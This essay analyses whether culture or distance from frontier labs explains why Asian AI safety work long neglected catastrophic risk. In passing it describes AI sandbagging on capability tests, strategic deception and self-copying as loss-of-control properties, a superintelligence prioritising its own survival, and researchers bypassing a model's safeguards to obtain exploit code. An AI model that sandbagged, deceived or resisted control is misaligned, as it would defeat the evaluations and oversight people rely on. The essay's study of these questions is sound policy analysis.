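# Why AI Safety Work in Asia Has Said Little About Catastrophic Risk: Cultural and Structural Explanations

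## Catastrophic risk in Asian AI safety work and the two kinds of explanation

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, but the people who work on it focus on very different harms. Some study systems already in use, asking whether a loan model treats applicants fairly, whether a chatbot leaks private data, or who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. This work is usually called responsible AI. Others study catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, through misuse, accident or loss of control. In Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, governments and researchers long gave most of their attention to responsible AI and very little to catastrophic risk. By 2023, Britain and the United States had research groups and donors focused on catastrophic risk, and that November governments held a summit on it at Bletchley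 Park.

Some observers attribute the lack of attention to catastrophic risk in Asian AI safety work to culture, such as a Japanese tradition of stories about friendly robots. Others say that the companies building the most capable models and the money for this kind of research are outside Asia, and that countries trying to catch up have little wish to slow down. If the cause is a country's place in the AI industry, its safety work could change within a year or two, but if the cause is culture, change would probably take longer.

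"Asia" in this debate means a few countries that differ greatly, from the city-state of Singapore to India, with its 1.4 billion people. Haggard and McKinney (2026), in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, warn against assuming a single "Asian model" even for Japan and South Korea. South Korea has a comprehensive, binding AI law, in force since January 2026, while Japan's 2025 act promotes AI and puts no obligations on developers. The gaps are wider elsewhere. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) point out in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* that Singapore chaired a session at the Bletchley Park summit, which Thailand and Vietnam did not attend.

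### What the terms cover

There is no agreed threshold for a catastrophe. California SB 53 (2025), archived in AGORA, sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The term also covers human extinction, which would be a vastly larger harm.

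A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The California law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations in training and requires yearly reviews from 2027 to keep the definition up to date with the technology.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* that there is "no clear path to regaining control", which distinguishes it from an ordinary malfunction. Specialists disagree about how seriously to take the possibility. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties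 that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-copying, and called the case "weakly plausible". That label describes the quality of the evidence, which came from systems available up to mid-2025, rather than the odds of disaster. An official in Tokyo or Delhi who set loss of control aside in 2023 was therefore not ignoring settled science, and an explanation that treats the official's silence as a failure to recognize the danger assumes too much.

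Work on catastrophic risk includes testing whether a new AI model could help a novice make a pathogen. If a dangerous model detects the test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, the lab could get a reassuring score and release it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists tests that work despite sandbagging among the field's most urgent needs.

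Responsible AI starts from a different concern, the harm that current models can already cause. *Astra* (2026), an Indian framework for assessing AI risk, cites a finding that financial advice from language models often uses religious framing or favours the user's own group. A bank that deploys such a model to customers immediately has a fairness problem, even if the model never becomes more capable. The framework therefore proposes adding caste, religion and geography to the categories that safety testers use.

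Catastrophic risk work and responsible AI overlap. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds against separating them sharply, and calls the habit of defining the whole field by disasters from future systems the "Catastrophic Conception". Language testing, for example, can serve both. Ee and Kraprayoon note that a prompt in a less common language can bypass a model's safeguards, so a Thai-language safety filter, which looks like local responsible AI work, also makes it harder for someone in any country to get help with an attack.

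But people do draw this line when they set budgets and agendas. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact from their 2026 edition to focus on risks at the frontier. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, saw the edition's purpose differently, writing in a foreword that for India and the Global South AI safety "is closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness".

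An AI safety institute, or AISI, is a government body that studies and tests the safety of AI models. In November 2024, Singapore's AISI joined its American and British counterparts in the first international pilot of joint testing for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run. These institutes differ considerably. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) described Britain's as a directorate inside government, the American one as a setter of standards, and Singapore's as a unit in a research university with a focus on trust. The founding of an AISI is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how much its government cares about catastrophic risk.

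### The starting point

The first complaints that Asia gave too little attention to catastrophic risk came from people who wanted to change that. *AI risk hub in Singapore* was an early post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, which directs money and careers to where they are expected to do the most good. It reported general agreement that awareness in Asia needed raising, but also a conventional wisdom that most outsiders who tried to raise it would make things worse.

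Official texts from those years partly support the complaint. Japan's "Social Principles of Human-centric AI" of 2019 covers education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness, accountability, transparency and innovation, all framed as ways of putting people at the centre. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, from the same year, is based on the principle that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair. South Korea's ethical guidelines of 2020 rest on human dignity, the public good and technology that is fit for its purpose. Mass harm is not a main topic in any of them. One exception is a Japanese draft from 2017, meant for discussion abroad, which included "controllability" among its nine principles years before loss of control reached the agenda of summits. Only a systematic coding of the documents can settle whether words like that expressed concern about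 mass harm under a milder name.

In India, the competing priority was access to computing power. People who had negotiated a 2023 ministerial declaration on AI told Chaudhuri that such access mattered at least as much as safety and risk, which they regarded as the preoccupation of Britain and the United States.

Organisers of AI safety work in Japan gave a similar account. In 2023 the British company Conjecture and the Tokyo company Araya held a two-day meeting there on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Their *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* said that AI safety was discussed in Japan but that alignment had "received very little attention". Three years later Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of the group AI Safety Tokyo, wrote that AI risks, existential ones especially, are "almost unheard of" among Japan's politicians and general public.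 *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, by an engineer who works on evaluations for the Japanese government, said that until quite recently lack of awareness was the biggest hurdle in every Asian middle power (a state that cannot set the course of AI alone but can influence the rules).

These sources have reason to describe the field as neglected because they are trying to build it, and Koskinen was seeking about $2.1 million for Japanese safety groups at the time. But Josephine Teo, a Singaporean government minister with no such appeal to make, said something similar at the panel *AI Safety at the Global Level*. She described her part of the world as keen to adopt AI and perhaps "still only becoming much more aware of the extent of the risks".

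### Worry, salience and action

Much confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish between what people feel, what a society talks about and what a government does.

Private worry, meaning what a person would admit to a friend or a pollster, is common in Japan. The surveys gathered in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* show high anxiety among workers about losing their jobs to AI, especially among the young and those on non-standard contracts. This contradicts the idea that Japanese people are uniformly at ease with machines, but because the anxiety is about jobs rather than catastrophe, it cannot show that the public is secretly alarmed about extinction.

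Public salience is how prominent an issue is in research agendas, official documents, budgets and public debate. It can be low even when people would readily worry about the issue. When the organisers of the 2023 meeting surveyed participants afterwards, most expressed urgency and concern about alignment. Only 27 people had attended in person from Japan, and people who spend a weekend hearing about a problem are likely to think it important. Even so, the answers fit better with a topic that few people had encountered than with one that many had considered and rejected.

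Salience is also easy to mismeasure, because the result depends so much on what is counted. *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) addresses the charge that the summit India hosted that February had sidelined safety. Balaraman Ravindran, who led the drafting of India's AI governance guidelines, replied that more than 60 percent of the events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That may well be true, but a count that broad is almost no evidence of attention to catastrophic risk. It is just as easy to undercount such attention. The head of South Korea's institute told MLex, a regulatory news service, that safety institutes were turning from hypothetical threats towards the malicious use of AI. This need not mean a retreat from catastrophic risk, since a large enough cyberattack or a pathogen made with a model's help would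 be a catastrophe by any definition, including California's.

Policy action is what a government does with its laws, money and staff, and it can run ahead of public salience or lag far behind. South Korea announced its safety institute in May 2024 both to limit the harms of AI and, as Asia Business Daily reported, to "secure leadership" in the global AI race. Someone counting institutes would record this as a sign of concern. An engineer in Tokyo noted that a major Japanese newspaper put an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face on its front page a day after it happened, and then asked whether the Cabinet Office knew what it wanted. The strongest evidence of concern is a commitment that requires a government to give up money, growth or diplomatic goodwill, because a government would be unlikely to make one for show.

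### Cultural and structural explanations

A cultural explanation attributes the low salience of catastrophic risk to shared beliefs, values, stories or habits of communication. A structural explanation attributes it to incentives, resources, institutions or a country's position, which would affect any population in the same situation. If Danes or Brazilians running the same ministries, with the same budgets and the same distance from the frontier labs, would have written much the same guidelines, the cause is structural.

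Ravindran's explanation of his own choices is structural in this sense. He argues that existential risk is a fine topic for people who are "not relying on AI" for the most basic services, but the wrong place to begin where AI might bring health care and schooling to hundreds of millions. His argument does not depend on anything specific to India, and he applies it to the whole Global South.

Most cases are harder to classify as cultural or structural. Japan's safety institute sits inside an agency that answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency, and Japan AISI (2025) gives as one of its goals a framework that balances "Promotion of Innovation" with reducing risk. If an official there cut a paragraph on loss of control from a draft, the finished document would not show why. The reason might be cultural, such as a lifelong habit of not alarming superiors.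 It might instead be structural, because the ministry exists to promote industry and an official in any industry ministry in the world would make the same cut.

A claim by a lawyer in Tokyo, made in reply to Kadoi's forum question *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, can also be read both ways. The lawyer suspected that abstract arguments from premises to doom will never catch on in Japan because people there reason from context, and that the country's flexible, wait-and-adjust approach to AI rules reflects this. It might, but companies also tend to ask for flexible rules, so the approach could have a structural explanation too.

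Separating the cultural and structural explanations requires a case where one factor changes and the other stays the same. If responsibility for AI moves to a security ministry, and officials with the same schooling and manners begin to write about loss of control within months, then the mandate explains the earlier silence. If they stay silent, habit is the more likely explanation. Even such a case can't fully separate the two, because mandates create habits and voters' values shape mandates.

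### Who moves, when, and what they do

Almost any explanation can fit a single fact such as the low concern about catastrophic risk in 2023. Some countries have since changed. South Korea has its AI law, and Singapore now brings together scientists from 13 countries to discuss research priorities that include loss of control. A good explanation should therefore account for the initial low concern and also predict which countries change, when, and what they do next.

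A cultural explanation predicts that countries with similar traditions will behave alike, and a structural one predicts that countries in similar positions will. Timing is harder for a cultural explanation to account for. Traditions change over generations, so a sharp rise in concern within two years needs some other trigger, and a structural explanation has to identify a condition that changed shortly before. Sometimes, though, the trigger affects every country at once. When Singh observed that the risk picture had changed in the few months since the February summit, with models finding and exploiting software flaws by themselves, Ravindran corrected her: "Weeks." If alarm rises everywhere in the same month, the date can't distinguish the two explanations, and only the order and size of the responses are informative.

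Cultural explanations may be most useful for predicting what governments do once they decide to act. Such an explanation could predict that Japan will use guidance and consultation instead of penalties, even if it failed to predict the year in which Japan acts.

Structural explanations also have a weakness, because the same circumstance can support opposite conclusions. One person who replied to Kadoi asked why anyone should bother with Japan when the progress was coming from the United States. On this view, distance from AI development makes catastrophic risk someone else's responsibility. Teo draws the opposite conclusion. She tells visiting counterparts that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but has to care how aircraft are built and maintained because it depends on its airport. Both arguments are sensible, so anyone who uses distance as an explanation has to say in advance which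 one should prevail, and where.

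## The cultural explanation

The fullest list of cultural reasons for Japan's silence on catastrophic risk comes from Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo who would like that silence to end. Yamakawa is also a director of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit founded in 2023. In the thread *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, Yamakawa gave eight reasons why the country tends to be passive about existential risk, the part of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's survival.

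Four of the eight explanations are cultural. Polytheistic beliefs and anime about friendly robots lead people to see AI as a partner and so underestimate its dangers. "Sontaku", the habit of acting on what one guesses a superior wants, keeps people from raising unwelcome subjects. A preference for discussing specific situations makes abstract debate about extinction difficult. Agile governance, Japan's policy of adjusting rules as technology changes, often delays action on long-term risks.

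The other four reasons could hold back any country. People don't realise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities at most tasks, may be feasible, and they struggle to believe in a danger so large. These two reasons are psychological, and the remaining two are structural. The discussion takes place mainly in English, and the rest of the world expects little of Japan because it has little presence in AI technology or risk strategy. So only half of the reasons are cultural, and Yamakawa did not rank them.

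Some of the cultural explanations are open to dispute. Agile governance, for instance, has an identifiable author, Hiroki Habuka. In *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, he said that he wrote several white papers on the idea at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and that he became interested in digital policy while studying on the American West Coast. On the language barrier, two members of AI Safety Tokyo played down the lack of machine translations in a discussion of *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers*, because Japanese readers can already get as many as they want in their browsers. One of them thought that Japan instead lacked an answer to why Anglo-American views on AI should matter there.

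### From belief to research topics and official wording

Affection for robots, impatience with speculation and reluctance to alarm superiors could each keep catastrophic risk off the agenda, but in different ways.

Habuka suggested that Japan's fondness for robots may come from animism, the belief that spirits live in things as well as in people. If animals, trees and stones have spirits, computers might have them too. Manga and animation then supplied robot characters. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts American films such as *The Terminator* with the Japanese film *Sayonara*, in which an android reads poems to a young woman who is dying after a nuclear disaster. A researcher who grew up on stories like *Sayonara* may find it more natural to study how people and machines can live together than how people would control a hostile machine.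 An official with the same background might write about coexistence and "human-centred" AI. Habuka cited the robot-friendly culture as one reason why Japanese policymakers have pushed so hard for AI adoption. He also cited an ageing population and a shortage of workers, which would give any government a reason to favour automation.

Attitudes to uncertainty are separate from attitudes to robots, since someone can dislike robots and still have no patience for arguments about what AI might do in twenty years. The Tokyo lawyer who doubted that abstract arguments would ever catch on in Japan described two ways of reasoning from the same premises. People who reason abstractly arrive at a very small chance of one specific disaster and call for preventing it now, while people who reason contextually arrive at a high chance of social disruption and call for gathering information urgently. Researchers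 who find only the contextual argument convincing will study harms with documented cases and data, and officials who share that view will commission surveys.

Habuka explained Japanese regulation in a similar way. He reasoned that because AI works by statistics and probability, it often amplifies existing risks, which each industry's rules can cover. Self-driving cars, medical devices and credit scoring all have a regulator. Loss of control doesn't belong to any industry, so each industry's guidelines can easily leave it out.

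But a cautious culture could also produce more concern. Another participant in the thread pointed out that Japan is known for being risk-averse and expected grounded arguments to do well there. On this view, the problem lay with the people making the arguments. The participant had just spent a weekend discussing AI safety without meeting anyone who had run a system on which lives depended, such as an airline or a nuclear plant.

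Sontaku can keep people quiet about catastrophic risk whatever they believe about robots or probability. An official who leaves loss of control out of a draft to avoid alarming a superior may be privately worried, but the superior never hears this and concludes that nobody is worried. A young academic choosing a thesis topic under a senior professor may avoid the subject for the same reason.

Sontaku, the habit of acting on whatever people believe their superiors want, would explain why a silence lasts, but it can't explain why the superiors were uninterested to begin with. If a minister began asking about loss of control, the same habit would lead everyone below to produce papers on it.

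Sontaku and affection for robots also imply different levels of hidden worry. People who are silent because they like robots should have little, whereas people who are silent out of deference may have a great deal.

### Experiments on what people want from AI

Most of the experimental evidence concerns attitudes to machines. Ge and colleagues started from a theory in cultural psychology that European Americans tend to see a person as separate from the surroundings and acting on them, while Chinese people tend to see a person as connected to surroundings that also act on the person. If AI counts as part of the surroundings, Chinese respondents should be more willing to let it influence them.

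The main survey, run online, had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read about one of six imagined systems, such as an AI that manages a home or protects wildlife, and rated how important it was for people to control it and to feel connected to it. Respondents then made nine either-or choices about their ideal AI, such as between one with autonomy and one with very little. The table's last column gives the share of the total variation in answers that is associated with a respondent's group.

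| Measure | European American | African American | Chinese | Variation linked to group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for an AI with influence of its own (1 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The two groups differed even more on some individual choices. Judging from the averages, about 76 percent of the Chinese respondents wanted an AI with autonomy, compared with 28 percent of the European Americans. About half of the Chinese respondents preferred an AI that deals with people on its own terms, compared with a fifth of the European Americans.

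The Chinese respondents were about nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and 70 percent of them were men, compared with 46 percent of the European Americans. The differences in their answers remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. But the measures were new, and control and connection were each measured with a single question.

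None of the questions was about how dangerous AI is. The closest to loss of control was about how important it is to control what the AI does. It produced the smallest gap, and the Chinese average was still well above the middle of the scale. Across the whole sample, people who cared more about connection cared only slightly less about control (a correlation of −0.24, which explains about 6 percent of the variation). This isn't surprising, since people can want connection with something and still know it is dangerous.

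The preference for an AI with influence of its own is better evidence for the cultural explanation. People with this preference tended to care less about control, and the link was stronger, with a correlation of −0.48. People who would like an AI to act spontaneously and set its own terms may be slower to see autonomy as a hazard.

Surveys record what people say they want, but economic games with real money can show how they behave. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people recruited in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. In one of the two games, the first player could end the game at once, with 30 points for each side, or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player got nothing. When the first player was human, 66 percent of the Japanese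 second players and 75 percent of the Americans chose the equal split. When the first player was an AI, 56 percent of the Japanese and 34 percent of the Americans did.

The Japanese players who took advantage of an AI also reported more guilt than the Americans who did, rating it 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The players also had to predict what their partner would do. Across both games, 57 percent of the Japanese players expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 63 percent of the Americans, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Japanese players treated the AI more kindly than the Americans did, but didn't trust it more. The stakes were tiny, with a bonus of at most 200 yen, and the experiment took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, but it is the clearest evidence that warmth towards machines is different from confidence in them.

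One comparison, *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), did measure perceived risk. It found that people in China, Europe and the United States saw ordinary traffic surveillance as equally risky, but Chinese participants saw AI-powered surveillance as less risky than the others did. The gap therefore has something to do with AI, not just with being watched. But a traffic camera is very different from a system that no one can shut down, and familiarity with such cameras could explain the gap as easily as tradition could.

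It is also unclear how well results from China apply to Japan, which the cultural explanation is mostly about. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) found that Chinese users approached chatbots more socially, while Americans approached them more as tools, and linked this difference to a belief, common in East Asia, that machines can have a soul. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* describes a similar expectation that a history of animism makes people in Japan and South Korea more willing to attribute a mental life to robots.

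But *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a study in which people in ten countries used a real chatbot, found that participants in Japan and South Korea, like those in the United States and Germany, were among those who saw it as less humanlike. Participants in countries culturally further from the United States tended to see the chatbot as more human, but with only ten countries the pattern could be chance (correlation of 0.52, p = 0.127). Karpus and colleagues also cite a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and South Korea had more exposure to robots than Westerners and liked them less, possibly because they knew what robots could actually do. In opinion polls, Japanese respondents are also much gloomier about AI than people elsewhere in Asia, which is hard to reconcile with the friendly-robot story.

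Culture seems to affect how people treat AI and what they would like it to be. But these experiments studied members of the public, mostly with everyday products or small games. They didn't test the several further steps needed to explain why a professor chooses a research topic or why a ministry's guidelines leave out catastrophic risk.

### Coexistence as a response to danger

The strong version of the cultural explanation is that people who expect to live happily with AI don't see it as a catastrophic threat, and that concern will stay low for as long as their cultural tradition lasts. Yamakawa is the hardest counterexample for this version to explain.

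*Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) called for a new field devoted to coexistence with superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. The proposal acknowledges the influence of Japanese culture, and much of its language is about partnership and mutual benefit. But it starts from the bleak premises that a superintelligence will probably arrive, that it will probably put its own survival first, and that people should plan on the assumption that they cannot control it as they wish.

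One suggested project is to estimate when humans would stop being useful to such a system. Another is to consider weapons against it, such as switches for a worldwide electromagnetic pulse, and to bluff about having kill switches, though Yamakawa warns that this could destroy trust. Coexistence here is a plan for surviving after control has failed, so it is hard to see its author as someone made complacent by friendly robots.

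Yamakawa's *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, from June 2025, makes the connection to culture explicit by invoking Japan's tradition of welcoming robots as companions. It also warns of catastrophic outcomes from uncontrollable AI, and argues that the Western emphasis on guardrails and alignment may fail as systems become more autonomous. One reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would itself require solving the alignment problem. Another replied that the manifesto implied both spending more on alignment and looking for ways humanity might still do well if control failed.

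Kadoi, who had started the thread on promoting alignment in Japan, returned to it about a year and a half later. Kadoi also came from an animistic and polytheistic background, and felt that many people in Japan were asking how AGI and humanity could prosper together. The AI Alignment Network (2026) has since set up a chapter on "intelligence symbiosis". Yamakawa chairs the chapter, which is looking for researchers in fields such as AI immune systems.

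These few committed people show only that the tradition and the concern can go together, not that they often do. ALIGN itself said on OIST's page for a public forum on AI governance, *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), that few Japanese researchers worked on long-term risks.

The Japanese government's behaviour also counts against the strong version. Habuka recalled that in early 2024, within months of the Bletchley Park summit, Japan seemed to be moving towards regulating the most powerful models. A concept paper from the ruling party and then a Cabinet Office white paper recommended it. By February 2025 the government's expert group had backed away from regulation and returned to voluntary measures and existing laws. A defender of the strong version could say that Japan had returned to its tradition, and Habuka did regard the 2024 papers as the exception in a policy that had changed little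 since 2016.

But he said Japan had retreated because advanced models are hard to assess, the United States had repealed its order on AI, Europe was worrying about overregulation, and an election had left Japan's parliament fragmented. None of these reasons involves robots or deference. He also thought the 2024 move towards regulation had probably followed developments in Europe and the United States. Officials from the same culture moved towards regulation and then away from it in about a year.

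The moderate version, that culture can slow and shape concern without preventing it, holds up better. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* makes this kind of claim when it attributes Japan's preference for non-binding rules and emphasis on innovation to the country's culture and social background. That claim is about the style of policy, and does not establish how worried policymakers are. The moderate version also fits Yamakawa's work, in which Japanese ideas about companionship shape the answer to a danger that Yamakawa takes very seriously.

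### Who moves, when and how

If the strong version is right, Japan should remain slow to address catastrophic risk even with more AI companies, more research money and better access to frontier models. India should be slow too if polytheism is what matters, since Hindu tradition has at least as many gods as Shinto. Concern should grow only as people with different stories and beliefs reach senior posts, and new safety money would go mostly to familiar topics such as companion robots and trustworthy products. South Korea is a useful case because researchers who study robots often group it with Japan.

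In the moderate version, outside events such as a dangerous new model or pressure from an ally trigger the response, and these habits delay it. Japan should therefore respond later than a country with the same exposure to AI and fewer of these habits. If the lawyer is right about concrete reasoning, a well-documented accident should influence Tokyo more than another ten years of essays on superintelligence. Japan's response should begin with information-gathering, and some of its research should be about living with AI that people cannot fully control.

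If sontaku, or deference to the unspoken wishes of superiors, explains the silence, concern should stay nearly invisible until someone senior shows an interest, and then spread quickly through the ranks below. If a Japanese prime minister declared loss of control a national priority, ministries would be full of proposals on it within months. If affection for robots were the explanation instead, the announcement would give officials no reason to change what they were working on.

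## Distance from the companies that build frontier models

Nobody in Tokyo runs a company that builds frontier models, and this may explain why Japan has said little about catastrophic risk better than attitudes toward robots or deference to authority do. On this view, concern about catastrophic risk begins with the people who build the models and spreads through the people and institutions nearest to them. People in countries further away learn about the dangers later and in less detail, and can do less about them. Proximity here means how close a country is to frontier model development, measured by its models, computing power, laboratories, staff and access.

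### How concern would spread from the labs

The people who build a model learn what it can do before anyone else. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its own staff, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had already spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic named no other government, and officials in most of the world could start testing them on launch day at the earliest.

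Even then, a tester with only the public version may misjudge what the model can do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when Fable's safeguards block a request about hacking, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An institute in Delhi that tested Fable for dangerous cyber skills would partly be measuring Opus 4.8, and might conclude that there was little to worry about.

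Staff who move from AI companies into government can bring concern about catastrophic risk with them. Britain's institute hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. But people who change jobs bring whatever their old employer cared about, so these moves may spread knowledge of the technology without spreading concern about its risks. Ha Jung-woo ran an AI centre at the South Korean internet company Naver before becoming the country's first presidential AI secretary. When he took over as vice chairman of the president's AI council in August 2026, he called for home-grown frontier models and faster approval of data centres (Nam, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026).

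Regulators also tend to think about companies they have power over, since officials who can't stop a model have less reason to work out when it should be stopped. The US government stopped Fable and Mythos with a letter, and Anthropic complied at once. A letter from the Australian government could at most have stopped sales in Australia.

### Measuring proximity

The simplest measure is a count of models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, lists notable models, chosen for their performance, historical significance or citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses this list to credit the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five, four of them from LG. Britain and France had one each. The chart covers only selected places and omits Japan, Singapore and India, so their absence doesn't mean they produced none. A broader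 Epoch count of language models, reported in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), has the same top three, with 104 for the United States, 62 for China and nine for South Korea.

A notable model can still be well behind the frontier. South Korea's five notable models put it third in the world, yet Ha said the country still had to catch up with the leading group. The count for Britain is probably too low, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but Stanford HAI lists its models under Google in the tally by company.

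Computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPUs are the chips that train most AI models) and China had 15 percent. That left about a tenth for everyone else, including Japan and France, which used to be leaders in supercomputing. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses Epoch's data up to August 2026 to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models.

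Chips can also be located in one country and owned by a company in another. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a company in Seattle may control the chips in a Mumbai data centre. South Korea has a national programme for 260,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that about 80 percent of the chips in the wider pipeline it tracks were still only announcements by companies and governments.

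Offices and staff are harder to interpret as measures of this distance. OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in 2024, but a sales team there gives Japanese officials much less early knowledge than a research lab would. According to Stanford HAI, Singapore and Switzerland have the most AI researchers and developers per person in the world, but neither appears on its chart of notable models.

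Access to models before release may be the most relevant measure of distance for safety work. The US and British governments had this access for Fable. *'Revolutionary': Albo Inks Massive AI Deal*, a news story about Australia's agreement with Anthropic on joint safety evaluations, reports that Japan also has a formal arrangement with the company. An agreement on joint evaluations doesn't guarantee that a government sees each model before launch.

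The table shows these figures alongside the month each government announced a safety institute. The server figures come from MUFG and include servers of every kind, so they reflect general digital infrastructure rather than capacity to train frontier models.

| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Installed servers (millions) | Safety testing with Anthropic | Announced a safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
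| United States | 50 | 33.4 | Before Fable's launch | November 2023 |
| China | 30 | 21.2 | None named | February 2025 |
| South Korea | 5 | Not listed | None named | May 2024 |
| Britain | 1 | 2.7 | Before Fable's launch | November 2023 |
| France | 1 | 1.6 | None named | January 2025 |
| Japan | Not listed | 2.2 | Formal arrangement | December 2023 |
| Singapore | Not listed | Not listed | None named | May 2024 |
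| India | Not listed | 2.0 | None named | January 2025 |

### Ranking eight countries

The announcement date is a crude measure of official engagement with catastrophic risk, but it is public, and it distinguishes the countries better than whether they signed the Bletchley Park declaration, since all eight did.

Suppose we measure proximity by each country's number of notable models, with the three unlisted countries tied for last. The United States fits the theory, because it ranks first on models and was joint first to announce an institute. India also fits, ranking near the bottom on both, and South Korea nearly does. Japan doesn't fit at all, because it announced its institute third, ahead of South Korea and France. Britain announced its institute earlier than its one model would suggest, and China, second on models, was the last to announce one.

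The rank correlation is 0.08, on a scale from −1 for exactly opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones, which is practically no relationship. Without China it rises to 0.40. The measure is also most doubtful for China, because it already had binding rules for generative AI in 2023, before any government had announced a safety institute.

The result is very different for access to Anthropic's models. If the United States and Britain share first place, Japan is third and the other five tie, the correlation is 0.88. That is above the threshold of about 0.74 for statistical significance at the 5 percent level with eight countries. But the causation may run the other way, because AI companies sign testing agreements with safety institutes, and a government may need to found one before it can get much access. The measure also covers only one company.

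Japan's early institute is enough to show that a country doesn't need many notable models to create an official safety body. But eight cases are too few to show how much proximity matters in general, since leaving out one country or changing one measure changes the result from no correlation to a very strong one. The cases also aren't independent, because governments copy one another and attend the same summits. Following one country while its circumstances change is more informative, and 2026 provided an unusually good opportunity to do so.

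### Exposure to models built elsewhere

A country can be far from frontier AI development and still be exposed to its consequences. Its exposure is how much it stands to lose from frontier models, wherever they are built, through attacks, accidents or a sudden loss of access. For example, a hospital in Osaka may run the same software as one in California, so a model that can break into the California hospital could also break into the one in Osaka.

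This distinction hardly mattered until Anthropic developed its Mythos models, because earlier models could do little damage. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes how the company released the first Mythos model earlier in 2026 only through Project Glasswing, a limited-access programme. According to Anthropic, that model's successor, Mythos 5, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model then available and all but the most skilled people.

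On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) said that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it, and that assumptions about cyber risk could be out of date within months. Australia and New Zealand joined the warning although neither has a frontier lab. Membership of an alliance can evidently make up for some of a country's distance from frontier companies, but Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India are not members of the Five Eyes.

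### The export control of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department.

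The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order took a useful tool from America's allies without taking this ability from its adversaries.

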